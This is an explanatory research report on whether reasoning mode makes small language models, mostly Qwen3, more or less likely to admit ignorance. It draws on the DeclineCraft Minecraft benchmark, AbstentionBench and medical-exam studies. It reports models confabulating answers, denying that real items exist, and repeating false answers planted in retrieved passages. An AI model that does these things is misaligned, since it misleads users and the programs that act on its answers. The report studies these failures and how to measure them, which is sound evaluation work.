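# Reasoning Before Answering and the Admission of Ignorance in Small Language Models

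## What is being compared, and what counts as admitting ignorance?

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a probability to every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete. It stores what it learned in training in its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities from the text so far. The small models in this report either have up to about 15 billion parameters or are commercial "mini" and "nano" models whose makers do not disclose the size. Small models tend to store fewer facts than large ones, so they more often get questions those facts don't cover, and it matters more whether they admit ignorance.

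Many small models can answer in two ways. In direct answering, the model gives its final answer at once. In reasoning mode, it first writes a reasoning trace, a working text that the user usually does not see. The trace can help because each new token depends on the text so far, including any intermediate results the model has written. The gain is large on mathematics. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, ran Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a set of competition problems. It solved 63 percent with reasoning on, at an average of 11,394 tokens per response, and 24 percent with reasoning off, at 4,062 tokens.

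Enough reasoning can solve a competition problem, but it can't recover a fact the model never learned. A reasoning trace might still help the model detect that the fact is missing. Reasoning could therefore also change abstention and calibration. Abstention is a final response that acknowledges that the model lacks what it needs to answer. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

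### The reasoning switch

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, but the model needs a single string of text. Software called a chat template joins the messages, marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and leaves the string open where the assistant's reply should start. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes the template for Qwen3, the model family that most of the research on small models uses. In Qwen3, the reasoning trace sits in a thinking block, between an opening and a closing marker. To switch reasoning off, the template writes both markers with nothing between them, so the model continues from a text in which the thinking already appears to be over.

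This works because the model has seen such texts in training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers fine-tuned their largest models on a mix of examples with either a full or an empty thinking block before the answer. A user can also ask for either mode by typing a short flag into a message, and in a long conversation the model follows the latest flag. Without any instruction, it reasons. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the small models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, got both modes from the largest ones rather than going through the whole procedure. This was done first by fine-tuning and then by distillation, in which a small model learns to match a large model's output.

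A switchable model uses the same weights in both modes, but the design of the switch varies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found in early experiments that explicit flags changed the mode more reliably than cues in the template, and it dropped the empty thinking block. Some models have no switch because their makers trained them always to reason. Researchers can still push such a model towards a direct answer by filling the thinking block with a fake remark, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and closing it, a method that *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) reproduces. All these methods change a few tokens of text and leave the weights the same, so they strongly influence whether the model reasons but don't guarantee it.

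### Three comparisons

The cleanest way to study reasoning is to run the same model on the same questions with reasoning on and with it off. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) did this with five Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Weights and prompts were identical in both runs, so the main difference was the template signal that turns reasoning on or off, and the text it triggered.

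Pass rates fell by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points with reasoning on, but between 10 and 20 percent of the prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 8.3 percent of the prompts went from fail to pass with reasoning on, and 11.8 percent went from pass to fail. A flat average can hide similar changes in abstention, so comparing the same questions with and without reasoning is more informative than comparing two overall rates. The direction of the effect also depended on the model family. Three of four models in Tencent's Hunyuan family improved with reasoning on and the fourth stayed level, so a result from Qwen3 alone is weak evidence about small models in general.

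Running the same model with its reasoning mode on and then off isolates the effect of using that mode. It cannot show the effect of training for that mode, because the model has had that training in both runs. A switchable model with reasoning off is a poor substitute for a model that never learned to reason, as results from Wang and colleagues show. They fine-tuned one seven-billion-parameter base model separately on reasoning answers, on direct answers and on a mixture. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the mixed model with reasoning off scored 77 percent and averaged 2,971 tokens, while the model trained only on direct answers scored 53 percent and averaged 430 tokens.

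Researchers study the effect of reasoning training by comparing a reasoning-trained model with its instruct version, which is trained to follow instructions but not to write long traces. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets about when a model should decline to answer, uses two such pairs: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. None of the four is a small model. The models in each pair share an architecture and original training data, so neither can explain a difference between them. But the reasoning model has had extra training and also writes a trace, so if it abstains less, the comparison alone can't show which of the two is responsible. A developer can still use the comparison to predict what will happen when one model replaces the other.

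The remaining comparison adds "think step by step" to an ordinary instruct model's prompt. The prompts then differ, and a change of wording can alter an answer by itself. Senthil Kumar used the built-in switch to reduce this confound. A model without training in long reasoning traces may also reason differently from a reasoning model. Findings from step-by-step prompts show the effect of that instruction, and applying them to reasoning mode requires assuming that the two have similar effects.

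### Models that keep reasoning with the switch off

Any comparison with direct answering assumes that the model answers without reasoning first. Lei, Lin and colleagues tested this assumption in *Thinking Inertia* (October 2026) on six models, of which only Qwen3-4B is small. With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, they had a separate model, GPT-5.5, read each question and any visible text before the final answer, then judge whether that text contained a step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question did not count.

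The result depended on the form of the question. GPT-5.5 labeled 5 percent of the responses to yes/no questions as containing inference, compared with 46 percent for multiple-choice questions and 99.7 percent for open-ended ones. When Lei and colleagues added an instruction to give the final answer directly, without any reasoning, the shares fell to 0.1, 5 and 62 percent. On the open-ended questions, this stricter instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points, averaged over the five models that allow reasoning to be fully disabled. The labels seem reliable, since five people who annotated a sample of 600 responses agreed with GPT-5.5 on 98.8 percent of them.

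Wang and colleagues had found the same behaviour in small models. With reasoning off, Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B left the thinking block empty but reasoned in the visible answer. On mathematics and science questions, a judge model labelled 92 to 100 percent of their responses as containing reasoning.

The leak is probably smaller in research on ignorance. Both open-ended test sets in *Thinking Inertia* consist of mathematics problems, which always give the model something to work out, while a question about an obscure novel offers much less to calculate. The multiple-choice results only partly support this guess. GPT-5.5 found inference in 60 percent of Qwen3-4B's responses on science and mathematics and in 16 percent on social science, but also in 57 percent on the humanities. The leak is also modest in volume. Qwen3-8B averaged 958 tokens on MATH500 with reasoning off and 4,384 with reasoning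 on. Since turning reasoning off greatly reduces it but does not eliminate it, a comparison between the two modes probably understates the effect of a reasoning trace, most of all on mathematical questions. All of these figures concern visible text, and Lei and colleagues make no claim about computation inside the model that does not appear in the output.

### Kinds of ignorance

A model may be unable to answer a question for different reasons, and reasoning may not help equally with each. The model may never have learned the fact, because its training data lacked it or mentioned it too rarely. The question may concern an event after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The question may leave out information that anyone would need to answer it (a missing-premise question). In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at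 the prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Or the question may rest on a false premise, such as by asking what year a living author died.

These cases differ in where the evidence of the gap lies. A missing premise can be detected from the question itself, because a model that works through the problem will eventually need the dog's weight, which the question doesn't give. The wording of a question doesn't show whether the model has learned the fact it asks for. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates this with pairs of questions such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" Only the second, about an invented book, is beyond the model's knowledge, but both have the same form, so the model has to gauge its own memory to tell them apart.

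False premises and events after the training cutoff are the hardest pair to tell apart. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a benchmark of questions about the video game Minecraft, includes a question about how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The game's developers added that item in 2025. A model whose training data ends earlier has no record of it, just as it would have no record of an item the user made up, so it cannot tell from the missing record whether the item exists.

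Other classifications differ. *AbstentionBench* also includes questions that nobody knows the answer to and questions whose answer depends on personal opinion. Itai and colleagues count refusals of harmful requests as abstention too. This report excludes those refusals because they follow from a policy, and the model may know the answer.

### Kinds of response

A model can respond in several ways to a question it cannot answer, and the copper horse armor question produced most of them. None of the models in these examples is small. Gemma 4 31B, with five passages from a Minecraft wiki in its prompt, replied that the text did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether the item existed, which is abstention. Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on and similar passages in its prompt, declared that copper horse armor is "not a recognized item in the game", put its value at 0 and offered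 the figure for golden armor instead. This is premise denial, in which a model asserts without support that something does not exist, when it could justifiably say only that it does not know. Llama 3.3 70B, without any passages, gave a value of 8 points. This is confabulation, a specific answer that the model's knowledge does not support.

The correct answer is 4 points. A model might produce it by a lucky guess, or because its training data contained the fact after all. Thakur and colleagues check for the second possibility by asking their unanswerable questions without any documents and scoring the answers against the up-to-date wiki.

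Premise denial is hard to classify because it resembles caution, in that the model declines to supply the requested value. It can even be true, if the user really did invent the item. Thakur and colleagues still count it as a failure because the model lacks the knowledge to justify the claim. The practical argument for their rule is that a denial can mislead where an admission of ignorance would not. A person who has just seen copper horse armor in the game will ignore the denial, but a program that acts on the model's answers may not detect the error. The argument is weaker when the premise is plainly false and the model has good grounds to know it. Correcting the user is then the right response, and it does not count as premise denial here because the model has support for its claim.

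Even people find it hard to tell abstentions, denials and attempted answers apart. Three annotators sorted 70 responses into these categories and agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge model matched their majority label on 96 percent of the responses. Most disagreements were over responses that say "I do not know" and then deny that the item exists, which *DeclineCraft* counts as denials.

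### Measuring abstention

The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. On its own it rewards a model that declines everything, so it needs a partner. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. In symbols:

correct abstention rate = abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ all unanswerable questions

over-abstention rate = abstentions on answerable questions ÷ all answerable questions

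The attempt rate is the share of answerable questions that the model tries to answer, rightly or wrongly, and it equals one minus the over-abstention rate. A good model has a high correct abstention rate and a low over-abstention rate. Kirichenko and colleagues call the correct abstention rate "recall" and control for over-abstention with precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Unlike the correct abstention and over-abstention rates, precision depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions in a test.

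The measured effect of reasoning can depend heavily on whether premise denials count as admitting ignorance. In an invented example, a model is asked 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Turning reasoning on changes 15 responses from abstentions to premise denials and changes nothing else.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions: abstentions | 40 | 25 |
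| Unanswerable questions: premise denials | 20 | 35 |
| Unanswerable questions: confabulations | 40 | 40 |
| Answerable questions: abstentions | 10 | 10 |
| Answerable questions: attempts | 90 | 90 |
| Correct abstention rate, strict | 40% | 25% |
| Correct abstention rate, lenient | 60% | 60% |
| Over-abstention rate | 10% | 10% |
| Attempt rate | 90% | 90% |

A strict score, which counts only admissions of ignorance, falls by 15 points, while a lenient score, which also counts premise denials as abstentions, doesn't change. From the same 400 responses, a researcher using the strict score would report that reasoning makes the model less willing to admit ignorance, and one using the lenient score would report no effect. If the lost admissions had become confabulations instead, both scores would have dropped. Comparing the changes in the two scores therefore shows whether the lost admissions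 became premise denials or confabulations.

This happens with real data as well. In *DeclineCraft*, across 13 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, most of them large, reasoning without documents lowered the strict score by an average of 14 points but raised the lenient score by only 1.9. The lenient rule suits a test made of false premises, where a denial is the correct reply. For facts that are merely too new or too obscure, only the strict rule measures whether the model admits ignorance. *AbstentionBench* defines abstention broadly, counting some responses that add caveats or point out what makes the question unanswerable, so its recall measures something different from the strict score in *DeclineCraft*.

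### What the judge reads, and what the token limit removes

Both benchmarks use another language model, given written instructions, as a judge to label responses. Kirichenko and colleagues normally show the judge only the final answer. When they added the reasoning trace, the judge found more expressions of uncertainty, but precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose makers trained it to interrupt its reasoning with "Wait" and criticise its own work. A passing doubt in the trace is not an admission to the user, who typically never sees it. A judge that reads traces will also tend to favour reasoning mode, since direct answering produces no trace in which to find doubts. This report therefore judges abstention by the final response alone, and Thakur and colleagues likewise remove the trace before judging.

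Removing the reasoning trace does not make the two modes perfectly comparable. If a model reasons in its visible answer when the switch is off, the judge sees any doubts in that answer, whereas the same doubts in reasoning mode would be removed with the trace. This could exaggerate how candid direct answers are. Neither benchmark measures the size of that effect.

Token limits can also distort the comparison. Reasoning traces can be very long, so every experiment sets a maximum, and some responses reach it before giving a final answer. Thakur and colleagues allow 16,000 tokens and exclude unfinished responses from their abstention rates. This removes only 1.9 percent of all responses, but the losses are uneven. When they matched each of the 300 unanswerable questions across the two modes, without documents, 272 pairs remained for Qwen3 4B but only 129 for the much larger Qwen3.5 35B-A3B.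 If a model tends to run out of tokens on the questions that are hardest for it, the remaining pairs are not a fair sample.

Suppose that, in the invented example with reasoning on, the model ran out of tokens on 10 of the 100 unanswerable questions and abstained on 25 of the other 90. The correct abstention rate is 28 percent if the 10 are left out and 25 percent if they are counted as failures. If the model would have abstained on all 10 given more tokens, the true rate would be 35 percent, and two thirds of the drop from 40 to 25 percent would be due to the token limit.

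The alternative is to force an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues stop the trace after about 4,000 tokens and make the model begin its final answer. A cap of that size can cut reasoning short, since Qwen3-8B's average response on MATH500 in reasoning mode is already longer. The Qwen3 developers built a similar mechanism, which cuts the trace at a chosen length and inserts the sentence "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now." That wording implies that there is a solution to give, and may itself push an uncertain model towards an answer.

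## What happens when reasoning is switched on in the same model?

The best evidence comes from *DeclineCraft*, a Minecraft benchmark that Thakur and colleagues published in October 2026. They tested 13 models on the same questions with reasoning on and off. Three of the models are small (Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B). When these three answered from memory alone, reasoning made two of them much less likely to admit ignorance and left the third's rate almost unchanged. When they also had documents to read, reasoning made all three more likely to admit ignorance.

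### How the questions become unanswerable

Minecraft suits this kind of test because its developers keep adding items and a public wiki records when each page appeared. Thakur and colleagues built two collections from the wiki, one of 2,642 pages as they stood on March 31, 2025, and one of 170 pages created after that date, up to September 2026. The 700 answerable questions come from facts in the older collection, and the 300 unanswerable questions come from facts in the newer one. When a model can look things up, it can search only the older collection.

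A large model, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, wrote the answerable and unanswerable questions by the same steps. It read three random passages from the older wiki and wrote a short scenario in a player's voice. A program then picked a passage related to that scenario, from the older wiki for an answerable question and from the newer one for an unanswerable question. For the unanswerable questions, the model listed facts that appeared in this passage but not in the closest older passages, then wrote a question answered by one of them.

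The copper horse armor question came out of this process. The player describes riding across the plains and charging a leap over a fence gate, then asks how many armor points copper horse armor would provide. The older wiki covers everything in the question except copper horse armor, and it gives values for leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. These scenarios make abstention harder. When Thakur and colleagues removed them for 10 models that had documents to read, the average correct abstention rate rose from 50.9 to 57.4 percent.

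A model could also do well by spotting telltale wording, so a filter rejected questions that contained words such as "new" or "recently", or a month or year. A simple classifier given only the phrasing, without item names, could then barely separate the two kinds of question, scoring 0.57 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another large model checked every question against the older wiki. The researchers also reviewed the unanswerable questions by hand and replaced 21 malformed ones.

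The design fails if a model saw the newer pages in training. This is a concern for Qwen3, because its developers publish no knowledge cutoff and released it in April 2025, just after the date of the older collection. To check, Thakur and colleagues tested the models on the 300 unanswerable questions without giving them any documents. The Qwen3 models averaged 7.8 percent. GPT-OSS 120B, a large OpenAI model with a published cutoff of June 2024, cannot have seen any of the pages but scored 19.8 percent, probably by guessing from older game rules. Since Qwen3 scored lower, nothing suggests that it had learned the new facts.

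Those lucky guesses point to a weakness in the benchmark. A model can guess the answers to some of the unanswerable questions by analogy, such as whether a new copper tool accepts an enchantment that iron tools already accept. A model that reasons this way and answers "probably yes" fails the test even if it is right. Thakur and colleagues defend this by arguing that nothing the model knows establishes that the old rule applies to the new case. That defence is reasonable when the model states its answer as fact, but an answer presented as a guess does less harm, and the benchmark scores both the same way.

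### What the models were told, and how the judge labelled them

The prompt instructed every model to say that it did not know when it lacked the answer, and to state what it would need to know. Low abstention rates in this experiment therefore occurred despite explicit instructions to abstain. The prompt included no warning that the game might contain items newer than the models' knowledge, and Thakur and colleagues have not tested the effect of adding one.

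The judge model was Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Besides the human check, Thakur and colleagues had two judges from other model families relabel 1,008 responses. One agreed with Gemma on 93 percent of them and the other on 87 percent. As in the human check, most disputes were over responses that admit ignorance and then deny that the item exists. In the human check, nine disputed responses were of this type, and at least two of the three annotators labeled seven of them denials. The annotators were computer science students who saw neither the model's name nor the judge's label.

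To test whether reasoning changed a model's behaviour, the researchers looked only at questions on which the model abstained in one mode but not the other. They called the difference significant if changes in one direction outnumbered those in the other by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the many comparisons.

### Answering from memory

Correct abstention without documents fell significantly in eight of the 13 models and rose significantly in none, so the 14-point average drop did not come from just a few models. The table gives the results for the three small models, without documents and with five passages from the older wiki in the prompt.

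| Model | Documents | Correct abstention, reasoning off | Correct abstention, reasoning on | Over-abstention, reasoning off | Over-abstention, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 27.3% | 13.2% | 15.7% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 23.0% | 22.2% | 7.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | None | 40.3% | 15.6% | 16.1% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Five passages | 50.7% | 62.9% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Five passages | 35.0% | 63.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
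| Qwen3 14B | Five passages | 52.0% | 59.2% | 1.1% | 2.4% |

From memory, the 4B model lost about half of its correct abstentions and the 14B model lost about three fifths. Both also abstained a little less on answerable questions, so part of the change is that they became more willing to answer in general. But abstentions fell more, even proportionally, on the questions where abstaining was right.

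Over-abstention is harder to interpret when the models have no documents. A question counts as "answerable" if the older wiki contains the answer, but a small model has not memorised the wiki. The three models attempted between 84 and 92 percent of the answerable questions but scored only 12 to 18 out of 100 for accuracy on them. Most of those attempts were wrong, and admitting ignorance would often have been the honest reply. The rise in the 8B model's over-abstention, from 7.7 to 14.7 percent, may therefore be partly an improvement.

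Reasoning did not help these models recall more. Accuracy without documents fell from 12.3 to 12.0 percent in the 4B model, from 17.1 to 12.2 percent in the 8B model and from 17.6 to 16.5 percent in the 14B model. These scores count unfinished responses as wrong, which makes reasoning look somewhat worse than it is. Even so, better recall does not explain why the models abstained less with reasoning on.

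Comparing different models would have suggested the opposite. On unanswerable questions asked without documents, GPT-5 mini and nano, which always reason, abstained 43 and 42 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which do not reason, abstained 0 and 11 percent of the time. OpenAI changed much else between the two generations, so reasoning may not explain the gap. The GPT-5 results do show that a small commercial model can reason and still abstain fairly often.

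### Which responses changed

Thakur and colleagues also compared responses to each unanswerable question with reasoning off and on. Over all 13 models and 3,404 matched questions, reasoning turned 372 abstentions into premise denials (claims that the item did not exist) and 51 premise denials into abstentions. Another 309 abstentions became attempted answers, while 132 attempted answers became abstentions. Slightly more than half of the lost abstentions therefore became premise denials.

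Reasoning had a large effect on Qwen3 8B's correct abstention without documents, but the effect ran in two directions, so the overall rate barely changed. Comparing matched questions makes the effect visible.

| Change in Qwen3 8B when reasoning is switched on | No documents (284 questions) | Five passages (298 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention to premise denial | 22 | 2 |
| Abstention to attempted answer | 24 | 4 |
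| Premise denial to abstention | 4 | 21 |
| Attempted answer to abstention | 38 | 69 |
| Net change in abstentions | −4 | +84 |

With reasoning switched on and no documents provided, the model stopped abstaining on 46 questions and started abstaining on 42 others, together almost a third of the matched questions. Reasoning stopped the model from guessing on some questions, but it also led the model to deny the existence of things it had previously said it did not know about. The two effects nearly cancelled out in the overall abstention rate.

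With reasoning switched on, the other two small models lost more abstentions than they gained. The 4B model lost 64 and gained 23. The 14B model lost 92, of which 55 became denials, and gained 19.

### If denials count as abstentions

Under the lenient rule, the average drop without documents disappears, with significant increases in five models and significant decreases in three.

With reasoning switched on, 34 of the 4B model's abstentions became attempted answers, and 11 attempted answers became abstentions. In the 14B model, the counts were 37 and 15. A shift from abstaining to attempting an answer is a loss even under the lenient rule, although shifts from attempted answers to denials could offset it in the lenient total.

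The strict score remains the better guide for items that are real but too new. Even so, switching reasoning on would make little difference on average to a user who only wants the model to avoid inventing a number, while a user who relies on the model to say what it does not know would see a clear decline.

### Answering with documents

In the second condition, called retrieval, a search program takes the player's full question and places the five best-matching passages from the older wiki in the prompt. For 91 percent of the answerable questions, these include the passage with the answer. The passages retrieved for unanswerable questions are related to the topic but lack the fact. The model may use its own knowledge as well as the passages.

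Retrieval made models much more likely to abstain when they should, whether or not they reasoned. Thakur and colleagues tested 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the average correct abstention rate rose from 17.1 percent without documents to 56.4 percent with them. The models also attempted 97.3 percent of the answerable questions with documents, up from 90.6 percent without them. Retrieval therefore made them better at choosing when to answer, not just more cautious.

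With documents in the prompt, reasoning raised the correct abstention rate of all three small models. The largest gain was in Qwen3 8B, from 35.0 to 63.4 percent. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, since a second run of the same model with reasoning off gave 37.0 percent. On the matched questions, most of the gain came from guesses that became abstentions. In the 8B model, 69 guesses became abstentions and 4 abstentions became guesses. The counts were 58 and 20 in the 4B model, and 45 and 4 in the 14B model. The move towards denial persisted, however, with 26 abstentions becoming premise denials in the 14B model and 6 denials becoming abstentions.

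The gain came with almost no loss on answerable questions, where over-abstention stayed below 3 percent in both modes and accuracy rose by 2.5 to 4.2 points.

### Why the result reversed in Qwen3 and not elsewhere

When documents were present, reasoning lowered the average across all 13 models by only 0.9 points, but the effect differed between families. The six Qwen3 models gained 11.6 points on average, and the other seven models lost 11.6. Five of the six Qwen3 models improved, while the 32B model stayed at about 52 percent. Among the other seven, Gemma 4 31B fell from 83.3 to 65.0 percent and Qwen3.5 27B from 36.0 to 15.6 percent.

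Across the matched questions, the Qwen3 models had a total of 283 attempted answers become abstentions and 61 abstentions become attempted answers. In the other seven models, those counts were 72 and 95. The other seven also shifted from abstention towards denial, with 214 abstentions becoming denials and 52 denials becoming abstentions. In the Qwen3 models, the counts were nearly equal, at 101 and 81.

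Thakur and colleagues do not identify a cause, so any explanation is conjecture. Documents may help a reasoning model because they give it something to check its answer against, which a model working from memory lacks. Given five passages, a reasoning model can find that they list four kinds of horse armor and that copper is not among them. The question then resembles one with a missing premise, where the gap is visible in the text. The change of prompt may also have contributed. With documents, the suggested reply is that the provided context does not contain the answer, which a model can verify more easily than a statement about its own knowledge.

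It is harder to explain why only Qwen3 benefited. The two Gemma 4 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, because with reasoning off they already abstained on 81 to 88 percent of the unanswerable questions. But the Qwen3.5 models started between 36 and 46 percent, no higher than most Qwen3 models, and still got worse.

Another possibility is that reasoning helps both groups detect the gap, but they describe it differently. A model that finds no copper horse armor in the passages can conclude that the passages are incomplete or that the item does not exist. Qwen3.5 tends to reach the second conclusion, and is one of only two families that denied more often than they abstained even with documents. This explanation fits the counts, but the judge labelled only final responses, so someone would have to read the reasoning traces to see whether the models that denied the item had first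 detected that the passages did not mention it.

The Qwen3.5 results are also less reliable than the rest because many of its reasoning responses ran out of tokens. This left only 162 to 244 of the 300 questions that could be matched with documents, compared with at least 291 for each small model.

### More searching

Thakur and colleagues also let the models judge whether the passages were sufficient and, if not, request up to two more rounds of search. This lowered the average correct abstention rate from 56.4 to 46.4 percent and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The small models followed this pattern, but they still abstained correctly more often with reasoning on. With extra searches, the 4B model abstained correctly on 40.0 percent of questions with reasoning off and 51.5 percent with it on. The figures were 33.3 and 52.7 percent for the 8B model, and 49.7 and 53.4 percent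 for the 14B model.

In one example, a player asked the large GPT-OSS 120B about the archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that the developers added after the older wiki's date. From memory, the model invented three archetypes. With five passages, it correctly abstained. After further searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube, treated the two creatures as the same and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes. More text gives a model more material for a plausible answer. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered average abstention across 11 models, from 56.8 to 51.7 percent, so follow-up searches may not be the only cause of lower abstention.

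### When a document is wrong

The passages in *DeclineCraft* are incomplete but true. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) on passages that contain a false answer. These are instruct models, so the experiment compares prompts and does not directly test reasoning mode.

To make a misleading set, Setiawan took a passage that answered the question and replaced the answer with another of the same type. In one case, the singer Tami Lynn became Anne Archer and the rest of the passage stayed the same. Setiawan put the altered passage in the prompt with four others that did not contain the answer, and counted only abstention as correct. One prompt instructed the model to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. A second instructed it to reason step by step about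 whether they were sufficient before deciding.

The step-by-step prompt cut the share of misleading questions the models answered, from 41.6 percent to 37.8 percent. It also made them abstain more often on questions they were known to be able to answer, from 8.7 percent to 11.5 percent when they were given three good passages and two irrelevant ones. Setiawan concludes that the extra abstentions are mostly on questions the models should have answered.

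The average gain came almost entirely from Phi-4-mini, whose answer rate fell from 43.1 to 25.7 percent on one question set and from 13.6 to 6.7 percent on the other. Qwen2.5-7B's rate changed by a percentage point or less on each. Llama-3.1-8B's rate stayed at 74.3 percent on one set and rose from 27.9 to 30.9 percent on the other.

The output format may have weakened the test. Every response had to contain four fields, which Setiawan lists as the decision, the answer, a confidence score and the reasoning. If the models wrote them in that order, they decided before writing any reasoning, and the instruction to think first was unlikely to work.

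Even with a better format, this kind of reasoning would have difficulty with false answers, because the model has to judge whether the passages contain enough information, and a passage with a false answer seems to. The same models under the same two prompts answered at most 1 percent of the time when the answer was absent, but many of them used a false answer when one was present. Across all the methods Setiawan tried, 60 percent of the answers to misleading questions repeated the planted name, and only 4 percent were correct. Checking the passages more carefully can reveal that something is missing, but it can't reveal that a fluent and relevant statement is false unless the model has other knowledge to compare it with.

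Setiawan tried supplying that comparison by having the models answer once with the passages and once from memory. The system abstained if the two answers conflicted and a model was confident in the one from memory. This cut the answer rate on misleading questions to 13.3 percent. But it also cut the answer rate when all the passages were good, from 79 percent to 33 percent, because a small model's memory is often wrong.

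Abstention on missing answers was nearly perfect in Setiawan's test, but the small models in *DeclineCraft* abstained only 35 to 63 percent of the time when given documents. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Setiawan told the models to answer only from the passages, while Thakur and colleagues also allowed them to use their own knowledge. When Thakur and colleagues gave six models a single passage and told them to use only that text, the models declined 93 to 99 percent of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33 to 78 percent of the answerable ones, in part because the passage often lacked the answer.

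### Medical multiple-choice questions

In *Knowing When to Abstain* (January 2026), Machcha, Yerra and colleagues report that reasoning slightly reduced abstention in Qwen models on medical exam questions. They used questions from MedQA and AMBOSS and added an option to abstain at a random position among the answers. In one version, GPT-4.1-mini also removed the detail that mattered most for the correct answer. Annotators who checked a sample of these questions judged abstention appropriate in 38 of 49 cases, but the Qwen models abstained in only 5 of those 38.

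The low abstention rate is informative, but the comparison between reasoning modes is weak evidence. The "thinking" results include Qwen2.5 models, which have no reasoning mode. For the small Qwen3 models on AMBOSS, the "thinking" abstention rates also equal the average of two other sets of results in the paper, one without worked examples in the prompt and one with four. When key information is removed, for instance, the 4B model's rates in those two sets are 14.1 and 24.7 percent, which average to its "thinking" rate of 19.4 percent. The "no thinking" rates match the results without examples. The comparison therefore appears to reflect the worked examples more than reasoning.

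The numbers do not drop consistently either. When key information was removed from the AMBOSS questions, the rate labelled "thinking" was higher than the other rate in the 4B and 8B models (19.9 percent against 10.6 in the 8B) and lower in the 14B model (23.3 percent against 31.4).

Machcha and colleagues also found that a step-by-step prompt made almost no difference to abstention. The prompt asked the models to explain their reasoning but told them they only needed to output the chosen option, so they may have done little reasoning before they answered.

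### The AA-Omniscience leaderboard

Leaderboards could add more pairs of results, if they test the same small model in both modes. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 factual questions and a score from −100 to 100 that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves abstentions unpunished. The leaderboard also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not fully correct:

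hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

A model that abstains on everything has a rate of zero, so this figure too needs a partner, in this case accuracy.

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B with reasoning off had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1 percent. The next lowest model had a rate of 12 percent. A one-billion-parameter model can evidently be made to avoid guessing without reasoning first. Determining whether reasoning would make it guess more or less often requires the same model's rate with reasoning on.

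## Does training a model to reason make it less willing to abstain?

Training a model to reason usually makes it less willing to abstain. In most comparisons, a reasoning-trained model abstains on fewer unanswerable questions than an instruct model from the same family. But the usual training problems all have answers, and most small models abstained far more often when researchers mixed in unanswerable ones. The choice of training problems therefore seems to matter more than reasoning itself, although the experiments don't fully separate the two.

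### AbstentionBench

The largest comparison comes from Kirichenko and colleagues. They built *AbstentionBench* by reviewing 82 existing datasets and keeping those with at least some questions that a model should abstain from answering. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some where it is unclear what the user wants to know.

Four of the datasets cover mathematics and science. For three of them, Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from well-known tests and deleted everything before the final question. A word problem might then ask how much someone earned without giving the hours or the wage. They also kept each original problem to measure accuracy.

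The judge was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It matched human labels on 88 percent of a sample of responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither is a reasoning model, so the judge's accuracy on reasoning models' responses is less certain.

The table gives averages over the whole benchmark for the two pairs of models.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
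| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | Reasoning | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Reasoning | 81% | 46% |

Correct abstention fell by 28 percentage points in the first pair and by 20 in the second. Kirichenko and colleagues report a drop of 24 percent in their abstract, which matches the mean of these two differences and so is best read as percentage points. The relative drops are larger, at about 39 and 30 percent. The instruct models are unlikely to have abstained correctly more often just because they refused indiscriminately, since a score that also penalises unnecessary abstentions showed the same trend.

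The DeepSeek model also abstained less on all four datasets in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets, but its accuracy rose substantially on only one. On two of the others, Llama 3.3 already answered more than 97 percent of the answerable questions correctly, so reasoning training could do little to raise accuracy.

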